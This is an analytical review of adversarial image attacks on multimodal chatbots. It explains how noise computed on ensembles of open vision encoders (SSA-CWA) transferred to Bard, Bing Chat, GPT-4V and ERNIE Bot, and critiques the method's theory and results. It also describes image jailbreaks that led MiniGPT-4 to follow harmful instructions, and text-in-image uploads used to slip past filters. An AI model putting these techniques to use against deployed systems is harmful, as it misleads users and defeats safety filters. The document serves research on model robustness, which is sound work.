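# Image attacks built on groups of open models and tested on Bard, GPT-4V, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot, 2023 and 2024

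## How the chatbots read pictures and how a picture can mislead them

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed by a small, computed amount so that a model misreads it. By 2023 researchers had studied such images for about a decade, mostly as a problem for image classifiers, which are programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list. In the summer and autumn of 2023, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and OpenAI let people upload pictures to their chatbots. The best-known test of whether the chatbots had the same weakness came from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered 100 pictures using only open models and gave them to four commercial systems. The systems got the main object wrong in between 22% of cases (Google's Bard) and 86% (Baidu's ERNIE Bot).

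### From picture to answer

A language model receives a sequence of words or pieces of words, each represented as a list of numbers, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It cannot process a photograph directly, so developers put a second network, the vision encoder, in front of it. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding.

The encoder takes in the pixel values of a picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The encoder turns these values into an embedding, which keeps what matters for recognising the content and drops most of the rest. Two photographs of ostriches should have embeddings that are close together even if hardly any of their pixels match.

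A connecting layer then converts the embedding into the form the language model uses for words. The open models MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA use a simple learned projection, while BLIP-2, another open model, uses a set of trained "queries" that extract the visual information. In MiniGPT-4, a picture takes up the space of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. The language model receives the picture and the user's question together and uses both to write its answer.

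In this design the language model never receives the pixels. If the encoder gives a photograph of an ostrich the kind of embedding that photographs of people usually get, the language model will fluently describe people. Dong and colleagues show a case like this, in which Bard correctly described the original picture as an ostrich on a dirt road but described the altered picture as four people, two adults and two children, walking down a dirt road.

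Companies can also add filters before and after this chain. A filter at the start inspects the upload. Bard rejected pictures in which it detected a face. According to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI ran uploads through a program that reads any text in the picture and scores that text for harmful content. A filter at the end inspects the answer before the user gets it. Developers can also train the model itself to refuse. Refusals make successful attacks harder to count, because a chatbot that declines a picture has neither read it correctly nor misread it. Researchers therefore report a separate rejection rate, the share of images that the chatbot declines to describe.

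### What makes an image adversarial

Adversarial images are notable because small changes are enough to spoil the description, whereas it would surprise nobody if a heavy blur or a black square over the ostrich did so. Researchers set a limit in advance on how much any pixel value may change, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Dong and colleagues set it at 16/255, meaning at most 16 steps up or down on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136. A value of 250 may fall to 234 but can rise only to 255, the top of the scale.

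In symbols, if x_nat is the natural picture and x the altered one, the rule is

‖x − x_nat‖∞ ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the ℓ∞ distance (read "ell-infinity"), the largest change to any single value. The budget limits the size of each change but not the total, so an attacker can change all 150,528 values by 16 but can't change even one by 17. Nearly every value therefore has 33 options, which gives roughly 10^228,579 permitted versions of one small photograph, and the attacker needs only one that the encoder gets badly wrong.

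Dong and colleagues call noise of this size imperceptible. Qi and colleagues call adversarial changes in general "quasi-imperceptible", which seems the safer word here because 16 steps can show up as grain on a plain sky or a white wall. A person would still easily see the ostrich.

The term "adversarial images" can be confusing because OpenAI's system card uses it for pictures with writing in them, such as a screenshot of a forbidden question, which users upload to get around the filters on typed text. Those pictures work when the model reads them correctly, whereas the images in the Bard study cause the model to misread them and don't need to contain any writing.

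### Attacking a model from inside and from outside

Finding a suitable image is fairly routine for an attacker with white-box access, which means having the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A program can then calculate, for every pixel value at once, whether raising or lowering it would bring the model's output closer to what the attacker wants. The program changes all the values slightly, trims any change that exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds of this procedure, known as projected gradient descent, to make their images.

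The procedure depends on changing pixel values by small amounts, which is impossible with words. When Qi and colleagues ran a comparable attack with text instead of a picture, the search took roughly 12 times as much computation. They also calculated that 32 tokens of text from a dictionary of 10,000 words allow about 10^128 combinations, while a picture that takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4 allows about 10^362,507 if there is no limit on how much the attacker can change the pixels. This is why both groups regard image input as an especially vulnerable part of a chatbot.

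Commercial chatbots give outsiders only black-box access. An attacker can upload a picture and read the answer, but doesn't know the model's weights, design or training data. One way around this is a query-based attack, in which the attacker sends the chatbot a series of slightly different pictures and works out from its answers which changes help. This requires a great many calls, each of which takes time or costs money.

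The other way is for attackers to do all the computing on their own machines. They make the adversarial image using an open model, called a surrogate, to which they have full white-box access, and upload only the finished picture to the closed model. If the image also misleads the closed model, the attack has transferred. Transfer can fail because the image may exploit a quirk of the surrogate that no other model shares, in which case the chatbot will describe the picture correctly. Attackers therefore commonly attack several surrogates, called an ensemble, at once with the same image, hoping that a picture that misleads all of them exploits a weakness the closed model also has. Dong and colleagues relied on transfer alone.

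It also matters what the attacker is trying to achieve. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gets the picture wrong in any way that counts, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model reports a particular thing chosen in advance. In the Tsinghua tests Bard described a panda's face as a woman's face, and Bing Chat described a panda's face as a cat's. Both count as successes, because any wrong animal or object would have done. If the researchers had set out to make the chatbots report a woman, Bing Chat's cat would have been a failure. The targeted task is harder, and it would be a mistake to compare the attack success rate of a targeted study directly with that of an untargeted one. (An attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that meet a study's own definition of success, and the definitions vary a good deal.)

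### What researchers knew by mid-2023

Attacks on open models already worked, and they could do more harm than making a model describe a picture wrongly. In June 2023 Qi and colleagues altered a picture of a panda, within the same budget of 16/255, so that MiniGPT-4 followed harmful instructions that it otherwise mostly refused. An input with that effect is called a jailbreak. The attack gave similar results on two other open models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, and transferred to some extent among the three. Success against MiniGPT-4 was still rather weak evidence that attacks would work on a commercial product such as Bard. According to Dong and colleagues, earlier work on chatbots with image input had covered only open models, and Bard should be harder to attack for several reasons: outsiders did not know how its maker had built or trained it, it was larger and performed better, and it had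 its own defenses.

### The four products

Google added image input to Bard on 13 July 2023, at first only in English. Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023), in *Bard’s latest update*, described the feature as bringing the capabilities of Google Lens into Bard. Lens is Google's visual search tool, which finds matching images and related web pages for a photograph. Google had announced the plan on 14 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard Gets Lens, Lens Detects Skin Conditions & Helps You Shop* (2023). In its own post on Lens, Google wrote that the tool would work "behind the scenes" to help Bard make sense of a picture.

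Google did not explain in either post what Lens passed to Bard. It could have been an embedding, a text label, search results or some mixture. This leaves some doubt about which part of the system the Tsinghua images misled. The researchers reasoned from the usual design, in which an encoder feeds a language model directly, and their images did change Bard's answers. But if Lens supplied labels or search results, Lens may have made the error and the language model may only have repeated it.

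Dong and colleagues tested Bard from 10 to 15 September 2023, using the update of 13 July. That version was soon out of date. On 19 September, Google began to roll out what it called Bard's most capable model yet (Google, 2023). Google renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February 2024 (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*).

Microsoft followed Google within a week. On 18 July 2023, Mehdi and Spataro (2023), in *Furthering our AI ambitions*, introduced Visual Search in Chat, a Bing Chat feature that let anyone upload a picture and ask about it, and said it used OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft renamed Bing Chat Microsoft Copilot in November 2023. A Microsoft support page updated in February 2024 explains that the service blurred faces before it sent a picture to the model, and that it might compare the picture with public images on the internet. The update came five months after the first Tsinghua tests, so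 the features it describes may not all have been in place when those tests were run in September 2023.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched ERNIE Bot in March 2023. It added image input at a developer conference on 16 August, as one of five plugins listed in AIwire's *Baidu Unveils Major ERNIE Bot Expansion at Wave Summit 2023* (2023). TechNode's *Baidu integrates three new plug-ins into ERNIE Bot* (2023) says the plugin produces text from images. The public got access to the chatbot on 31 August, according to DW's *China* (2023), less than a month before the Tsinghua group published its first results. A plugin is an add-on that a chatbot calls when needed, so a separate model may have read the picture and passed a description to ERNIE Bot. This is a guess, but it might help explain why ERNIE Bot was by far the easiest of the four to mislead. It is unclear when Baidu replaced the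 version that the researchers tested.

GPT-4V, short for GPT-4 with vision, came last. It is a model, whereas the other three are products. OpenAI finished training it in 2022 and in March 2023 began giving early access to a few users, among them Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people. On 25 September 2023 OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced that paying ChatGPT users would get image input over the following two weeks. Dong and colleagues had already published their paper, so they tested the same 100 images on GPT-4V on 13 October and added the result in a second version.

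Bing Chat also ran on GPT-4, so the four products were not four independent designs. But Bing Chat and GPT-4V responded quite differently to the same pictures, most visibly in how often they declined to answer. Microsoft may have used a different version of the model, or the difference may come from what Microsoft had built around it.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4V in stages. Developers lost access to the two preview versions with vision on 6 December 2024 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). The newer GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT on 30 April 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT*). Developers could still use GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface (Engadget, *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture*), but OpenAI later set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for several remaining versions, including GPT-4 Turbo.

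## How one image is computed against several open models at once

To mislead several open models (the surrogates) with one picture, Dong and colleagues used SSA-CWA to increase a simple measure of how badly all of them misread it. SSA-CWA combines two methods from research on image classifiers, the spectrum simulation attack and the common weakness attack. The mathematical case for the common weakness attack is weaker than it looks, and later tests suggest that the attack helps only with some choices of surrogates.

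### Two objectives

The more successful of their two objectives works on embeddings. Write fᵢ(x) for the embedding that surrogate number i gives to picture x. The attacker tries to

maximise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x_nat)‖₂², subject to ‖x − x_nat‖∞ ≤ ε

The double bars with a small 2 stand for straight-line distance. For each surrogate, the program squares the distance between the altered picture's embedding and the original's, and it adds up these squares across all the surrogates. It searches for the permitted picture with the largest total. Dong and colleagues used three vision encoders as surrogates: ViT-B/16, CLIP and the encoder from BLIP-2.

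The attack moves the ostrich image's embedding away from its original position, but the formula doesn't include a target answer. The attacker therefore doesn't choose what the language model describes instead, which in Bard's case was four people on a road.

The other objective covers the whole chain from pixels to words. The attacker picks a target sentence with words y₁ to y_L, and uses complete open chatbots as surrogates, in this case BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. Each of them gives a probability pᵢ to every possible next word. The attacker tries to

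maximise Σᵢ Σₜ log pᵢ(yₜ | x, prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), subject to the same limit

The total is highest when every surrogate assigns a high probability to each word of the sentence in turn. Any wrong description would count as a success, but the attack aims at one sentence because a picture has many correct descriptions. If the attack only made "an ostrich on a dirt road" less likely, the chatbot could answer "a large bird on a track" and still be right.

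The embedding objective did better on Bard. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, and because commercial language models are much larger than the open ones.

### Why a few surrogates can mislead the attacker

The attacker maximises the average over three or four surrogate models, as a substitute for the average over every model that might receive the picture. Using so few models creates the same problem as training a classifier on too few examples. The adversarial image may exploit a quirk of its surrogates, much as a classifier that has seen only three photographs of ostriches may learn to recognise the dirt road in the background.

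Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into mathematics. They define the transferability error as

TE = L_P(z*) − L_P(z)

L_P is the average loss over all models, where a higher loss means a worse mistake. z is the picture the attacker found, and z* is the permitted picture with the highest average loss. The paper proves that TE is at most twice the largest gap between the average loss over the surrogates and the average loss over all models. It also bounds a measure of how easily an image can overfit the ensemble. For standard networks, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of surrogates, so halving it takes four times as many surrogates.

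In practice more surrogates do help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked between 1 and 64 classifiers at once and found that the success rate on unseen models grew roughly with the logarithm of the number. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points. (In a small test on Bard with 20 pictures, three surrogates also did better than one or two.)

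But plain averaging failed in the larger ensembles. Different models' gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so their average shrank towards zero and the search stalled. Liu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Bard study, found that the common weakness attack avoided this problem.

Yao and colleagues also recommend surrogates that differ from one another. This is compatible with the common weakness attack, which is designed to make surrogates agree, because an attacker can choose very different models and then look for an image that misleads all of them in the same way.

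### The common weakness attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to make a small ensemble more effective, because every extra surrogate adds computing time.

They define the loss so that a lower value means a more thoroughly misled model. One can picture it as a landscape, with every possible picture a location and the loss its height. Each model has its own landscape. Let pᵢ be the low point of model i nearest to the current picture x. Close to that point, the height is approximately

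Lᵢ(x) ≈ Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

The Hessian matrix Hᵢ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. There is no slope term because the slope is zero at a local minimum.

The first term is the height of the low point itself. Chen and colleagues set it aside, citing results that the low points of neural networks are nearly all as deep as the deepest. Those results concern the weights of a network during training, though, and it isn't obvious that they carry over to the pixels of a picture. This leaves the second term, for which they prove

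E[(x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)] ≤ E[‖Hᵢ‖_F] · E[‖x − pᵢ‖₂²]

E is the average over models, and ‖Hᵢ‖_F expresses the curvature as one number. The right-hand side is small when the landscapes are flat around the picture and every model has a low point close to it. A picture with both properties is called a common weakness.

Flatness matters because the landscape of an unseen model will differ somewhat from those of the surrogates. A small shift puts a picture in a narrow pit back on high ground, but does little harm to one in a wide basin. To find wide basins, Chen and colleagues adapted a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation. The program first moves the picture slightly uphill, in the direction that weakens the attack, and calculates the way down from there. This step diverts the search from narrow pits but has little effect in wide basins.

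For closeness they used the surrogates one after another instead of averaging them. One round of the full attack goes like this:

1. The program averages the surrogates' outputs and moves every pixel value about one step (on the scale of 0 to 255) in the direction that makes the attack worse.
2. From this point it calculates the first surrogate's gradient, rescales it to length 1, combines it with the earlier ones and moves the picture accordingly. It does the same with the second surrogate from the new position, and so on through the ensemble.
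3. It compares the final position with the position at the start of the round and adds the difference to a running total from earlier rounds, known as momentum. Every pixel value then moves 3.2 steps up or down from where it started the round, depending on the sign of the total, and the program trims anything outside the budget.

Chen and colleagues ran 10 rounds for each picture, and Dong and colleagues ran 500.

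Stage 2 uses the surrogates one after another, which is meant to encourage agreement between them. The second surrogate's gradient is computed after the first has shifted the image, so it depends on both surrogates' loss landscapes. If the shifts are very small, the total movement is approximately the sum of the gradients plus a smaller term. Averaged over the possible orders of the surrogates, this term points towards images on which the gradients are more alike.

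### An example with two pixel values

An example with a picture of two pixel values and an ensemble of two surrogates shows why it helps when the surrogates' gradients agree. In this example, each gradient is an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction that improves the attack fastest on that surrogate. A small step improves the attack on a surrogate in proportion to the dot product of the step and the arrow, which is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates.

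Suppose the arrows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8, so they point in similar directions. A step equal to their average, (0.9, 0.3), gains 0.9 on each surrogate, compared with 1 for a full step along that surrogate's own arrow. A full step along the first arrow alone still gains 0.8 on the second surrogate.

Now suppose the arrows are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), with a dot product of −0.6. Their average is (0.2, 0.4), and the joint step gains only 0.2 on each surrogate. The gain is small partly because the average arrow is short, but stretching it to length 1 raises the gain only to 0.45. A step along the first arrow alone would now lose 0.6 on the second surrogate.

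The real attack's final step keeps only the sign of each coordinate in the average. Both averages have two positive coordinates, so the two pixel values go up by the same amount in either case. If each goes up by 1, the attack gains 1 and 1.4 on the two surrogates when the arrows agree, and 1 and 0.2 when they do not.

### Do the two theorems hold?

The bound on curvature and distance depends on an assumption. To prove it, Chen and colleagues replace the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is safe only if sharpness and distance are unrelated. They assume that the covariance of the two is zero. (Strictly, the proof needs this for the squared distance, which would follow if sharpness and distance were fully independent, as they suggest.)

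The bound can fail without the assumption. Take two models and a single pixel value. If one model has curvature 1 and squared distance 1, and the other has curvature 3 and squared distance 3, the true average of curvature times squared distance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but the bound, which multiplies the two averages, is 2 × 2 = 4. If the squared distances are swapped, the true average is (3 + 3)/2 = 3 and the bound holds.

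The harmless case seems more likely among the surrogates. The loss rises faster around a sharp low point, so the best joint image tends to lie near the low points of the sharpest surrogates. An unseen chatbot isn't used in the search, so there is no similar reason to expect its low point to be near that image.

The theorem behind the sequential steps has a more serious problem. It reads

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖x − pᵢ‖₂² ≤ −(2M/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ gᵢ·gⱼ

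where n is the number of surrogates, gᵢ is the gradient of model i, and M is the largest value of ‖Hᵢ⁻¹‖_F² among them. The left-hand side is an average of squares and can never be negative. When the gradients agree, their dot products are positive and the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality is false in exactly the situation that the attack is supposed to bring about.

The agreeing arrows from the example show this. If both landscapes are round bowls with curvature 1 in every direction, both low points are at distance 1, so the left-hand side is 1. M is 2, and the right-hand side is −1.6.

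The proof in the appendix contains a condition that the printed theorem lacks. Chen and colleagues start from

Σᵢ ‖x − pᵢ‖₂² ≤ M Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖₂²

which is sound as long as the quadratic approximation is. They rewrite the right-hand side as M times the squared length of the summed gradient, minus 2M times the dot products. They then set the summed gradient to zero, on the ground that x is the best picture for the ensemble. So the theorem holds only at a point where the gradients cancel out.

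At such a point the dot products must add up to zero or less. With two surrogates, the gradients are either exactly opposite or both zero. The greatest possible "agreement" is therefore zero, which the attack reaches when each surrogate's loss is at its own low point. That is a sensible place for the search to end, but the theorem doesn't justify preferring gradients that point the same way during the search. The example gives a better reason to prefer them, since a joint step then improves the attack on every surrogate.

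Even the best permitted picture may not meet the condition, because the summed gradient need not be zero there. Many of the picture's pixel values may be at the edge of the budget, where the gradient still points outward but the limit stops them from moving further.

The argument that sequential steps encourage agreement requires very small steps, but Chen and colleagues set the step size in stage 2 to 50. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a gradient of length 1, spread evenly over 150,528 values and multiplied by 50, would move each value by about 33 levels out of 255, twice the entire budget before trimming. They tried other sizes and found that success rose with the step size before levelling off or falling, so the setting works, but it isn't clear that it works for the reason given.

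The paper's own measurements add to the doubt. It reports the cosine similarity between gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Among the surrogates, the similarity was 0.185 with the older momentum method and 0.193 with the common weakness attack. Between surrogates and unseen models, it rose from 0.024 to 0.032. These increases are very small, and it would be surprising if they explained the attack's large gains on some classifiers.

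Flatness has more support from later work. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a link between flatness and transfer, though the difference between models also matters in the proof. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks that combined two kinds of flatness transferred better than attacks that relied on one.

### Random changes in frequency space

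The spectrum simulation attack deals with the shortage of surrogates by distorting the picture at random before each calculation, so that one model behaves a little like several. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, noticed that different classifiers usually rely on the same parts of a picture but on different frequencies in it. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture.

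A standard calculation, the discrete cosine transform, rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own strength. Long and colleagues change those strengths with the formula

T(x) = IDCT(DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M)

DCT is the transform, and IDCT turns the result back into pixels. The symbol ξ stands for random noise added to every pixel value, with a standard deviation equal to the perturbation budget. M is now a table of random multipliers between 0.5 and 1.5, one for each wave pattern, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. One copy of the ostrich may therefore have softer feathers and a stronger outline, while the next has sharper feathers and a weaker outline.

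At every step, the program makes 20 distorted copies of the picture, calculates a gradient for each and averages the gradients. The attacker uses these copies only for this calculation and never uploads them. The usual budget applies to the final picture.

The random changes also give the search an initial direction when it uses the embedding objective. The altered picture starts out identical to the original, so without the random changes, the distance between their embeddings and the gradient of that distance would both be zero.

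Long and colleagues tested whether the frequencies mattered by applying the same random changes directly to the pixels. With the classifier Inception-v3 as the surrogate, changing the frequencies gave a success rate 15 percentage points higher on average than changing the pixels. Adding spectrum simulation to the momentum method raised the share of images made on Inception-v3 that misled another classifier, Inception-ResNet-v2, from 47.2% to 85.8%.

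SSA-CWA uses the 20 distorted copies in stage 2 of the common weakness attack. Chen and colleagues count 210 gradient calculations per surrogate for 10 rounds, compared with 10 for the momentum method. At that rate, the Bard study's 500 rounds with three surrogates require 31,500 calculations per picture.

### Results on image classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested the common weakness attack on 1,000 pictures and 31 target models, with a budget of 16/255. Sixteen of the targets had ordinary training, eight were hardened by training on adversarial images, and seven used other defenses, such as compressing or cleaning the picture first. The ensemble had six surrogates, of which four were ordinary models from the ResNet family and two were hardened models.

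SSA-CWA misled most of the ordinary models more than 99% of the time, and its success rate was still 97.5% when a diffusion model purified the images first. On the hardened models, the common weakness attack with momentum beat momentum alone by about 30 points. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the advantage over earlier methods on hardened models fell to about 5 points.

One additional experiment separates the parts of the attack. The table shows averages of the success rates reported for each model.

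| Method | 16 ordinary models | 8 hardened models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 70% | 30% |
| Repeated gradient steps with momentum | 82% | 37% |
| Flatness step, no momentum | 84% | 36% |
| Sequential steps, no momentum | 90% | 74% |
| Flatness and sequential steps, no momentum | 85% | 77% |

Almost all of the gain on hardened models comes from the sequential steps. Chen and colleagues explain that in an ordinary average, the other surrogates outweigh the one that resembles the target, while their method makes full use of it. This seems right, but the gain may come more from rescaling the gradients than from agreement among the surrogates. Stage 2 gives every surrogate's gradient the same length, so the four ordinary ResNets no longer outweigh the two hardened models.

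If so, the gain should disappear when the ensemble contains no hardened models. It nearly did when Chen and colleagues repeated the test with only the four ordinary ResNets. On the hardened targets, adding the common weakness attack raised the momentum method's average from 34.8% to 36.7%, but lowered spectrum simulation's from 49.2% to 44.9%. The latter combination, SSA-CWA, also did worse than spectrum simulation alone on all three vision transformers among the ordinary targets, scoring 71.7% against 81.4% on ViT-B/16, for example. Chen and colleagues describe SSA-CWA as superior in this experiment too, which is true for the other 13 ordinary targets but not for the three transformers or the hardened average.

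### Comparisons under equal conditions

Other researchers have since compared the methods using the same surrogates, targets and budget. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed and tested more than a hundred transfer attacks in a common framework in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Their ensemble consisted of four ordinary convolutional networks, an older type of image model than the vision transformer. Plain averaging had a success rate of 66.8%, and the common weakness attack had 59.7%.

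Those averages include the four surrogates themselves, which nearly every ensemble method misleads. Without the surrogates, the gap widens to 52.2% against 43.2%, and on the four vision transformers it widens further, to 54.4% against 39.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind outperform plain averaging, but their table supports that for only one of the four methods they cite, and by 0.3 points.

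Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, found a similar result while testing their own competing method. With momentum, the common weakness attack succeeded in 40.3% of cases on vision transformers and 44.3% on convolutional networks, while plain averaging succeeded in 39.3% and 46.3%.

The benchmark may be a little unfair to the common weakness attack. After 10 rounds, the attack misled one of its own surrogates only 87.1% of the time, compared with 99.4% for plain averaging, so it may have needed more rounds. The ensemble also lacked a hardened model, and the method had done best when one was included. But an attacker who knows nothing about the target can't count on having a surrogate that resembles it.

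In the benchmark, spectrum simulation averaged 68.7% with a single surrogate, against 38.3% for the momentum method, though it needs 20 times as many gradient calculations. By 2026, newer ways of transforming the image had scored higher, with the best reaching 91.2%.

None of these classifier tests used the ensemble from the Bard study, whose three encoders were not specially hardened but were trained on different data and for different purposes. The most direct evidence comes from a small trial that Chen and colleagues ran on Bard with 100 pictures. Adding the common weakness attack to spectrum simulation produced eight more wrong descriptions at each budget tested, 16/255 and 32/255.

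## The 2023 study of Bard and three other chatbots

All six researchers who wrote the common weakness attack paper also worked on the Bard study, which they describe as a follow-up to their small trial. Dong and colleagues ran 500 rounds of the attack instead of 10, added a second kind of attack, and also gave the altered pictures to chatbots from three other companies.

### How the test worked

The pictures came from a set of 1,000 photographs that researchers use to test adversarial attacks. The set dates from a 2017 competition linked to NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Its photographs are compatible with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train many image classifiers, so most show one obvious animal or object. This makes scoring easier because people are more likely to agree on the main object.

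Dong and colleagues took 100 of these photographs and altered each one within the budget of 16/255. The main attack used three encoders as surrogates: ViT-B/16, a network for labelling photographs; CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions; and the encoder from BLIP-2. They kept the settings of the earlier paper except for the number of rounds.

The researchers then uploaded the images with the prompt "Describe this image". They had no control over what each product did to an image before a model received it. Products may shrink or compress uploads, which can remove fine noise, so an image that misled a chatbot had also survived any such processing.

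An attack succeeded if the chatbot misidentified the main object in the image. If Bard had correctly identified the ostrich but wrongly said it was on a beach, the attack would have failed.

The first version of the paper came out on 21 September 2023, six days after the last test on Bard, and already included results for Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot. The second version came out on 14 October, the day after the test on GPT-4V.

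### The success rates

The table gives the results of the main attack. With 100 pictures, each percentage point is one picture.

| System | Main object wrong | Declined to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% |

The four systems misidentified the main object in 0% to 4% of the original photographs. Bard misidentified none, but it declined one picture. The alterations therefore caused nearly all the errors in the table.

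How the noise was computed seems to have mattered a good deal, although this comparison alone doesn't show that, because any noise of that strength might have confused the chatbots. Elsewhere in the study, images computed on a single surrogate also carried noise, but they misled Bard on at most one picture in 20.

Transferred images rarely reach a success rate as high as the 86% against ERNIE Bot unless the target resembles a surrogate. Perhaps the plugin that read pictures for ERNIE Bot was built on an open encoder similar to one of the three surrogates, though this is a guess.

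The earlier trial on Bard is a useful comparison because it used the same three encoders, objective and number of pictures. With 10 rounds and a budget of 16/255, Chen and colleagues got 12 wrong descriptions and 4 refusals. They also counted 27 cases of what they call "blindness", which apparently means Bard answered as if it couldn't see the picture. When they doubled the budget to 32/255, they got 28 wrong descriptions, 38 cases of blindness and 4 refusals.

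Bard gave 10 more wrong descriptions under the longer attack at the same budget, a smaller increase than the 16 that came from doubling the budget. The extra rounds may not explain all 10, because the two tests may have used different photographs and Bard may have changed between them.

It's also unclear what happened to the blank answers. Dong and colleagues report only wrong answers and rejections, which together account for 27 of the 100 pictures on Bard. The longer attack may have turned blank answers into wrong ones, or some of the other 73 answers may have been blank or vague. If so, those 73 shouldn't all be counted as correct descriptions.

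### What the chatbots got wrong

The published wrong answers are fluent and specific. The chatbots described an ostrich as four people and a panda as a woman. Bing Chat also described a bald eagle as a cat and a dog, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots*. A user who couldn't see the picture would find no sign in answers like these that they were wrong.

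People, cats and dogs are also among the most common subjects of photographs. Since the main attack has no target answer, many embeddings could plausibly end up where those of ordinary pictures are most concentrated. But researchers naturally publish their most striking examples, and a handful of those isn't enough to tell whether the pattern is real.

The main figures all come from one prompt, "Describe this image", though Dong and colleagues also checked others. The wording probably matters little for the main attack, because the attacker computes the image without reference to any question. If the encoder passes on the embedding of a woman's face, a user who asks "What animal is this?" is no more likely to hear about a panda than one who asks for a description. A very leading question might still make a difference, since the language model uses the words of the question as well as the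 picture.

### One, two or three surrogates

To find out how much the ensemble contributed, Dong and colleagues repeated the attack on Bard with 20 pictures and different combinations of the three encoders. The success rate was 0% to 5% with one encoder, 10% to 15% with two, and 20% with all three.

These rates correspond to zero or one picture, then two or three, then four. The differences are so small that rerunning the test could easily change the order of neighbouring results. Still, the rates rise, as one would expect from the research on classifiers, and the 20% is close to the 22% from the full set.

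Each added encoder was also a different kind of encoder, so the test doesn't show whether the number of encoders matters more than their variety. Later work on newer chatbots, in which the attacker chose what the model should report, suggests that the best choice of surrogates depends on the target. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) compared adding BLIP-2 to a group of CLIP models with adding another CLIP model. BLIP-2 gave better results on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but worse results on Claude 3.5.

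*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) dropped BLIP-2 because images made on it transferred poorly. It used four versions of CLIP that cut a picture into squares of different sizes before processing it. An attacker starting today would probably not choose the three models used in 2023.

### Why the attack on sentences did worse

The second attack, which tried to make the models produce a chosen sentence, misled Bard on 10% of the pictures, less than half as many as the attack on embeddings. Bard declined 1% of these images, the same share as for the originals.

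Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between language models, which is plausible. An image tuned to make a small open model write a particular sentence may depend on features of that model that Bard's language model didn't share.

But the two attacks also differed in their surrogates. The sentence attack used BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which are closely related and all have the same vision encoder. An image that misleads all three may therefore exploit a quirk of that encoder, whereas the attack on embeddings had to work on three different encoders at once.

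The test with 20 pictures somewhat supports this explanation. With each encoder used alone, the attack on embeddings misled Bard at most 5% of the time. That is no better than the 10% for the sentence attack, so the advantage of attacking embeddings may have come largely from the variety of encoders. But the evidence is weak, because even if the true rate with one encoder were 10%, a test on 20 pictures would produce one success or none about 39% of the time.

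The sentence attack also had a harder goal. It has to move the picture in one particular direction, and if the picture gets only part of the way, the chatbot may still recognise the ostrich. Dong and colleagues did not run both attacks on the same encoders with equally demanding goals, which would be needed to settle the matter.

### What the researchers concluded

Dong and colleagues concluded that commercial chatbots with image input are vulnerable to attackers who can't see inside them. They ranked Bard as the most robust of the four and ERNIE Bot as the least, though the order depends partly on how one treats the pictures Bing Chat declined. They also judged Bard's defenses easy to evade, based on separate tests of its filters for faces and for violent or pornographic pictures.

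As results came in, Dong and colleagues broadened the study's emphasis beyond Bard. The first abstract was about Bard, "a competitive chatbot to ChatGPT", and mentioned the other products as further targets. The title still named only Bard when they submitted the work to a NeurIPS workshop later that year, but the new abstract presented it as a study of commercial models in general, "especially" Bard. It listed the 45% figure for GPT-4V before those for Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot.

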